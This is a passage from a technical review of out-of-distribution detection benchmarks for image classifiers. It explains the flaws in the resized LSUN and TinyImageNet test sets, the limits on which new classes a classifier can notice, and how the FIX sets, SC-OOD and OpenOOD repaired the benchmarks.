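*ImageNet-OOD* attributes the newer detectors' apparent improvement on earlier benchmarks to ID images that the classifier gets wrong. Suppose a classifier gets 80% of ID images right. With one detector, these images score higher than a random OOD image 90% of the time, and the misclassified ones do so 50% of the time. AUROC is then 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%. A second detector that only raises the scores of the misclassified images, so that they score higher than a random OOD image 70% of the time, gets 86%. It is no better at separating new classes from images the classifier gets right, and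 it is worse at flagging the classifier's mistakes.

ImageNet-OOD has its own bias, because about 400 of the ImageNet-1K classes are animals and the OOD set contains no classes of living things. A detector that gave every animal image a high in-distribution score and all other images the same lower score would get an AUROC of about 70% (0.4 + 0.6/2). It would be using image content rather than low-level artifacts, but it would not be recognizing new classes.

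*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* offers some evidence that the older dataset pairs were of some use for ranking methods. Open-set recognition is a neighbouring field that has long tested classifiers on held-out classes. In one of its tests, a classifier is trained on four CIFAR-10 classes, and 10 or 50 CIFAR-100 classes serve as the unfamiliar ones. Wang, Vaze and Han ran methods from both fields on both kinds of test, including LSUN (resize), and found a strong correlation between how well methods did on dataset pairs and on held-out classes. However, they left out the Gram-matrix and Mahalanobis detectors, whose rankings depended most on the choice of OOD set in Anirudh and Thiagarajan's results.

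The correlation also had limits at larger scale. Outlier exposure was the best method on the small datasets but performed poorly on ImageNet. Wang, Vaze and Han attribute much of its earlier success to overlap between the extra training images and the OOD test images.

### Which new classes can a classifier notice?

A classifier might be unable to notice some new classes at all. Long and colleagues worked this out for a linear classifier. Let $\mu_i$ be the average input for class $i$. They define the semantic difference space as all the directions in which the class averages differ:

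$$\mathcal{S} = \mathrm{span}\{\mu_1-\mu_2,\ \dots,\ \mu_{k-1}-\mu_k\}.$$

Under mild assumptions about training, the classifier's weights shrink to zero in every other direction. An input can then change by any amount in those directions without changing the output.

Suppose a classifier separates cats from dogs using two measurements, snout length and brightness. The average cat is at (2, 5) and the average dog at (6, 5), so the classes differ only in snout length. A new animal at (6, 9) is brighter than the average dog but gets the same output. The classifier is unsure about an animal at (4, 5), which is halfway between the classes. With ten classes, $\mathcal{S}$ has at most nine dimensions, while a CIFAR image has 3,072 colour values.

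Long and colleagues tested the idea on real images by changing the labels. They labelled 100 dog breeds from ImageNet either as 100 separate classes or as a single "dog" class alongside 99 classes of other objects. The figures are AUROCs for the softmax baseline.

| Training classes | New kinds of object (%) | New dog breeds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One "dog" class and 99 other objects | 81.1 | 51.4 |
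| 100 separate breeds | 95.2 | 74.0 |

With the merged labels, detection of a new breed was at chance level, and none of the other 14 detectors scored above 53%. The choice of labels affected the results far more than the choice of detector. Every detector can therefore fail on a held-out class simply because the classifier's labels didn't require it to learn what distinguishes that class from the others.

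Many classifiers respond to grain from bad resizing, which they shouldn't do if they ignore everything outside $\mathcal{S}$. The theory allows for this because, for nonlinear networks, the proof limits the response only within the range of inputs that training covers reasonably well, and CIFAR training images contain almost no grain. Long and colleagues found the same problem on ImageNet. They trained a linear probe on an ImageNet classifier's features to separate ID from OOD images. On ImageNet-C, which consists of known classes with added noise, blur and similar damage, the probe's AUROC was 98.7%.

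Li and colleagues draw a harsher conclusion, that a classifier trained only on known classes is unsuited to detecting new ones. Training a network to separate cars from trucks doesn't require it to learn features that distinguish dogs from both, so it may classify a dog as a truck with high confidence. They trained a ResNet-18 on airplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10 and tested it on dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats', and the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 53.7%.

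A classifier can also be uncertain about an image that contains nothing new. Many ImageNet photographs show several known objects, so the classifier is rightly unsure which label to give. When Li and colleagues tested how well scores based on the classifier's outputs separated just these photographs from ImageNet-OOD, AUROC was only around 60%.

Li and colleagues also estimated how much a better score could help. They trained a linear "oracle" on features from both ID and OOD images, a combination no real detector would have. Even with features from a very large network trained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than 5 points short of perfect. They call this error irreducible, which is too strong, since a nonlinear rule or features from earlier layers might do better.

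The larger loss came from not knowing which features to use. Using OOD images to pick the most useful feature directions raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But directions that helped on ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and wildlife photographs. Long and colleagues found a similar gap on SSB-hard, a set of new ImageNet classes chosen to resemble known ones. Their probe, which was trained on both sets, reached 96.8%, while the best of ten ordinary detectors reached 77.2%. Part of that gap may reflect differences in how the two sets were collected, which the probe can also learn.

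As Li and colleagues argue, nothing guarantees that a classifier will detect a new class, but their car-and-truck example is an extreme case. A network trained on 80 or 100 varied classes learns many features, and some happen to be useful for classes not in its training data. That is presumably why the plain softmax score ranked about three in four pairs correctly on both CIFAR-20 and the new dog breeds.

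## The repaired datasets and how far they replaced the originals

Tack and colleagues published replacements for the resized LSUN and TinyImageNet datasets in 2020. Two later projects also changed which images count as out-of-distribution and which datasets are used for testing.

### LSUN (FIX) and ImageNet (FIX)

Tack's team built LSUN (FIX) from 1,000 pictures sampled at random from each of ten scene classes in LSUN's training set, and ImageNet (FIX) from 10,000 pictures sampled from ImageNet-30, a selection of 30 ImageNet classes. They shrank the pictures with torchvision's `Resize` and released their code for generating both sets. Liang's team had not released the equivalent code for the ODIN sets.

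They left out four of the 30 classes to avoid overlap with CIFAR-10: airliner, ambulance, parking meter and schooner. Parking meter is not a CIFAR-10 class, but they presumably dropped it because photographs of parking meters often include a parked car. They filtered whole classes rather than individual images, so cars could still appear in photographs from the other 26.

ImageNet (FIX) has 26 classes instead of the 200 in TinyImageNet (resize), and none of them are cats or dogs, so it is not a cleaned copy of the older set. The cats and dogs in TinyImageNet (resize) overlap with the in-distribution classes, which should make that set harder. But the detectors in Tack's comparison scored higher on it than on ImageNet (FIX), so the overlap can't explain why they did worse on the replacement.

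The exclusions fit only CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 has classes for beds, couches and bridges, and LSUN has bedrooms, living rooms and bridges, so LSUN (FIX) has a large overlap with CIFAR-100. Tack's team also made no replacement for iSUN or for the crops with the black frame.

### SC-OOD sorts pictures by what they show

Yang and colleagues began with the classes that the paired datasets share. The old test counts it as an error when a CIFAR-10 detector accepts a golden retriever from TinyImageNet, even though CIFAR-10 has a dog class. They put the share of such images in TinyImageNet at around 15%, but their benchmark reclassifies 1,207 of 10,000 (12%) as in-distribution.

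They went through each collection twice, first by class and then by hand. In TinyImageNet, they matched three classes to CIFAR-10's cats (tabby, Egyptian and Persian) and six to its dogs, including Chihuahuas and German shepherds, and moved every picture in those classes to the in-distribution (ID) side. In the second pass, they looked for objects from the ID classes in pictures with other labels, such as a dog sitting in a green bucket.

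TinyImageNet's validation set, used because its labels are public, has 50 pictures per class, so the nine cat and dog classes account for only 450 of the 1,207 pictures. The rest must come from other matching classes, such as cars or frogs, and from the manual search.

The table that lists the cat and dog classes gives ImageNet's code for school buses beside "Persian Cat" and its code for king penguins beside "Yorkshire Terrier". These errors are probably only in the printed table, but anyone who rebuilt the split from those codes would move the wrong images.

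These are the numbers of pictures that Yang's team moved to the ID side.

| Collection | Pictures | Moved for CIFAR-10 | Moved for CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet | 10,000 | 1,207 | 2,502 |
| LSUN | 10,000 | 2 | 2,429 |
| Places365 (photographs of 365 kinds of place) | 36,500 | 1,305 | 2,727 |
| Textures | 5,640 | 0 | 0 |
| SVHN | 26,032 | 0 | 0 |
| The other CIFAR set | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |

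With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, the old test wrongly treated about a quarter of LSUN as OOD. The exact share depends on judgement. Almost every dining room contains a table and chairs, and both are CIFAR-100 classes. If any visible chair had counted, most of LSUN's indoor pictures would have been reclassified as ID, so Yang's team must have required the object to be fairly prominent. They give no rule for how prominent, and another team could easily arrive at a different count.

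"Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection" (SC-OOD) also replaced nearest-neighbour resizing with bilinear, but it does not name the library used, so it is unclear whether the resizing function antialiased. The SC-OOD version of LSUN is smoother than the ODIN version in either case, but without antialiasing it would have more resizing artifacts than LSUN (FIX).

### Is a TinyImageNet dog familiar?

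Yang and colleagues defended the re-sorting during peer review and printed their answer in an appendix. They described classic OOD detection as training a conservative model that flags changes in appearance as well as content. They objected that perfectly separating CIFAR cars from ImageNet cars is an impractical goal, because a model that did so would work only in a very narrow range of conditions and be of little use in an autonomous car. They presented SC-OOD as a separate task alongside the classic one. It defines the distribution by the labels alone, $p(y)$, whereas the classic task uses images and labels together, $p(x, y)$. Under SC-OOD, a model should accept the ImageNet car and classify it correctly.

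The argument assumes that the difference in appearance between the two sources is negligible, which can be checked using the paper's accuracy figures. Its ResNet-18 classified 95.02% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and 92.54% of the combined set after the 1,207 TinyImageNet pictures were added. The number of correct answers therefore rose from 9,502 to about 10,371, so the network classified about 869 of the added pictures correctly, or 72%.

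| Pictures | Accuracy of CIFAR-10 network (%) | Accuracy of CIFAR-100 network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The network's own CIFAR test set | 95 | 77 |
| Moved from TinyImageNet | 72 | 41 |
| Moved from Places365 | 85 | 81 |
| Moved from LSUN | – | 74 |

The assumption holds fairly well for the scene collections. The CIFAR-100 network did slightly better on the Places365 pictures than on CIFAR-100 itself. The assumption fails for TinyImageNet, where the CIFAR-100 network misclassified more than half of the pictures that a detector is supposed to accept under the benchmark, perhaps because the objects are smaller or partly hidden, like the dog in the bucket. A detector meant to catch the classifier's mistakes should flag many of these pictures.

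This makes deleting the disputed pictures look safer than moving them, and the same lead author chose deletion a year later. The old test was still flawed, because it counted accepting a TinyImageNet dog as an error even when the network correctly called it a dog.

### What OpenOOD kept and dropped

*OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) collected 35 methods and nine benchmarks in one code base. For the CIFAR benchmarks, it removed the overlapping pictures from TinyImageNet (1,207 or 2,502, depending on the benchmark) so that they no longer affect a detector's score. It also dropped LSUN. It divided the remaining datasets into near sets, meant to differ from the ID set only in content, and far sets, which also look obviously different.

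Zhang and colleagues revised the list in OpenOOD v1.5 the following year.

| Version | Near sets | Far sets |
|---|---|---|
| OpenOOD (2022) | The other CIFAR set, TinyImageNet | MNIST, FashionMNIST, Textures, Places365 |
| OpenOOD v1.5 (2023) | The other CIFAR set, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |

The only change to the list was SVHN replacing FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes. The instructions in the project's code release, OpenOOD (2022), give the same list as v1.5. Zhang's team explicitly excluded LSUN (resize) and TinyImageNet (resize), arguing that their artifacts make detection trivial. They give the number of pictures removed from TinyImageNet for CIFAR-10 as 1,203 instead of 1,207, as does the October 2024 journal version by Zhang and colleagues.

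Version 1.5 of OpenOOD also addressed overlap between the test data and the data used for tuning or training. Liang's team had tuned ODIN on images from each test set, and in the first OpenOOD the outlier images for training shared classes with the test images. Zhang's team set aside 1,000 TinyImageNet images from 20 classes for tuning and kept those classes out of the test. For methods that train on outliers, they started with the 800 ImageNet classes that are not in TinyImageNet, removed 203 that were relevant to CIFAR, and used the other 597.

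The classes are separate, but the image sources overlap. The tuning images and one of the near sets come from TinyImageNet, and the outliers come from ImageNet. A detector could therefore still learn, or be tuned to, whatever generally distinguishes ImageNet photographs from CIFAR's.

The filtering of Places365 for CIFAR-100 looks incomplete. According to both OpenOOD papers, the CIFAR-100 benchmark uses the same version of Places365 as the CIFAR-10 benchmark, with 1,305 pictures removed. But SC-OOD counted 2,727 Places365 pictures that show CIFAR-100 classes. Even if all the removed pictures were among these, 1,422 would remain on the OOD side, about 4% of the set. That is small compared with the old overlap in LSUN, but it prevents even a detector that judges content perfectly from getting a perfect score.

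### Near and far

Zhang's team sorted the CIFAR sets into near and far by what the pictures show. They expected the far sets to be easier because digits, textures and scenes differ from CIFAR objects in both low-level statistics and meaning. Their results, given here as average AUROC, only partly support this.

| Detector | CIFAR-10: near (%) | CIFAR-10: far (%) | CIFAR-100: near (%) | CIFAR-100: far (%) |
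|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 88.0 | 90.7 | 80.3 | 77.8 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 80.9 | 79.8 |
| ODIN | 82.9 | 88.0 | 79.9 | 79.3 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 89.7 | 58.7 | 69.4 |
| Gram matrices | 58.7 | 71.7 | 51.7 | 73.4 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.8 | 96.0 | 88.3 | 81.4 |

With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, the softmax baseline, energy and ODIN all did slightly worse on the far sets than on the near ones. "Far" describes the images, so a far set isn't necessarily easier for a given detector.

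The Gram-matrix detector performed close to chance on CIFAR-100's near sets and got 73.4% on the far sets. A detector that responds mainly to texture should show this pattern. Removing the grain eliminated the artifact that had made this detector look nearly perfect, but it can still score higher on the far sets by responding to how pictures look.

Outlier exposure shows the opposite pattern on CIFAR-100, where it scores highest on the near sets. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between its training outliers and TinyImageNet. The outliers resemble the test images in both content and source, so it is hard to tell which similarity helps the network.

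Some far sets are at least as easy to separate by a trivial rule as LSUN (resize) was. MNIST digits are grey, so the red, green and blue values are equal in every pixel. That is rare in CIFAR photographs, and a detector that only checked for colour would get an AUROC close to 100%. For SVHN, the smoothness score alone reached about 86% against CIFAR-10. Zhang's team did not hide these differences, and putting the sets in a separate group keeps them out of the near average. But a detector can still get a high far score without recognizing anything in the images.

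The next table sets out what each repair does about the faults in the ODIN pairs.

| Fault | FIX sets | SC-OOD | OpenOOD v1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grain from bad shrinking | Gone | Gone or much reduced | ODIN files excluded |
| Black frame on the crops | No crops | No crops | No crops |
| Familiar classes on the OOD side | Four classes left out, for CIFAR-10 only | Pictures moved to the ID side | Pictures deleted, but apparently not all of them in Places365 for CIFAR-100 |
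| Synthetic noise as a test set | None | None | None |
| Source other than CIFAR's | Remains | Remains in five of six sets | Remains in five of six sets |
| Scenes, digits or textures instead of objects | Remains in LSUN (FIX) | Remains in four of six sets | Remains in the four far sets |

Only the other CIFAR set on these lists avoids every fault in the table, and it needed no repair. Even there, what counts as new depends partly on how the classes are defined. CIFAR-100's pickup trucks count as unfamiliar because CIFAR-10's truck class includes only big trucks.

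### The old files stayed in use

Zhang and colleagues surveyed the test sets used in more than 100 recent papers from the main machine-learning and computer-vision conferences. They found no consistent choice of datasets, flagged some papers that used faulty or unrealistic ones, and noted that the inconsistency continued after the first version of OpenOOD came out. The survey shows that the repaired datasets had not replaced the originals by 2023, when it ends, but it doesn't show how common the originals are now.

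Some researchers reused the files even though they knew the problem well. In 2022, Anirudh and Thiagarajan measured how strongly resizing affects detectors, but in the same paper they averaged results over seven test sets, five of which were ODIN files. Wang, Vaze and Han included LSUN (resize) in their 2024 comparison of OOD detection and open-set recognition.

Software libraries also make the old files easy to get. The documentation of pytorch-ood, a Python library for testing detectors, has described both TinyImageNet (resize) and TinyImageNet (crop) as "often used as OOD data", and neither entry covered the grain or frames. In 2023, Zhang's team criticized the library for keeping the resized sets and called its benchmark results potentially unreliable. The library has since added the team's CIFAR-10 benchmark, so users can choose between it and the old sets.

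detectors, another Python library, has a loader that downloads the ODIN team's LSUN (resize) archive. The loader stores a checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents, which lets the program confirm that it has exactly the same archive as everyone else. This is good practice for reproducing results, and it also guarantees that every user gets the same grain. The loader's description links to the ODIN paper and contains no warning.

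Dadalto gave reproducibility as a reason for sharing the LSUN crops on Hugging Face. The dataset card's section on out-of-scope uses notes only that the images have no annotations and does not warn about the black frame. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for LSUN (r) for OOD Detection* offers the 10,000 resized images in the same way. Both cards credit the original photographs to Limin Wang and four others, although Yu, Seff and colleagues built LSUN.

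### Comparability

Researchers keep using the old sets mainly so that they can compare their results with earlier ones. Switching to the repaired sets makes this harder. In the table where Tack and colleagues introduced the FIX sets, six rows of results are copied from earlier papers on likelihood models, and all six are blank in both FIX columns. To fill them, Tack's team would have had to rerun each method, as they did for three other competing detectors.

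But the old columns are less comparable than they look. Four of the six copied rows have a figure for TinyImageNet, in a column that Tack's team identify as the ODIN team's resized set. At least two of those figures, 66.3% for Glow's plain likelihood and 71.6% for its corrected score, match the ones Serrà and colleagues reported, but Serrà's team had shrunk TinyImageNet themselves with bilinear interpolation. The column therefore compares detectors tested on grainy pictures with detectors tested on smoother ones. Grain tends to lower an image's likelihood, so plain likelihood would probably have scored higher on the ODIN files.

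Old scores near the maximum also leave little room to compare methods. Yang and colleagues noted in *OpenOOD* that scores on some benchmarks had passed 99%, and that a further rise from 99.2% to 99.4% no longer means much.

OpenOOD supplies trained networks from three separate runs, a program that downloads the test sets, and a public leaderboard. Authors can therefore compare a new detector directly with some 40 others that Zhang's team ran on the same images. The FIX sets came with only the results in one paper.

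An author who still needs the older numbers can report results on the original and repaired sets in separate columns, as Tack's team did. Averaging the two would let a detector make up for failing to detect kitchen images in the repaired set by catching the grainy ones in the original.
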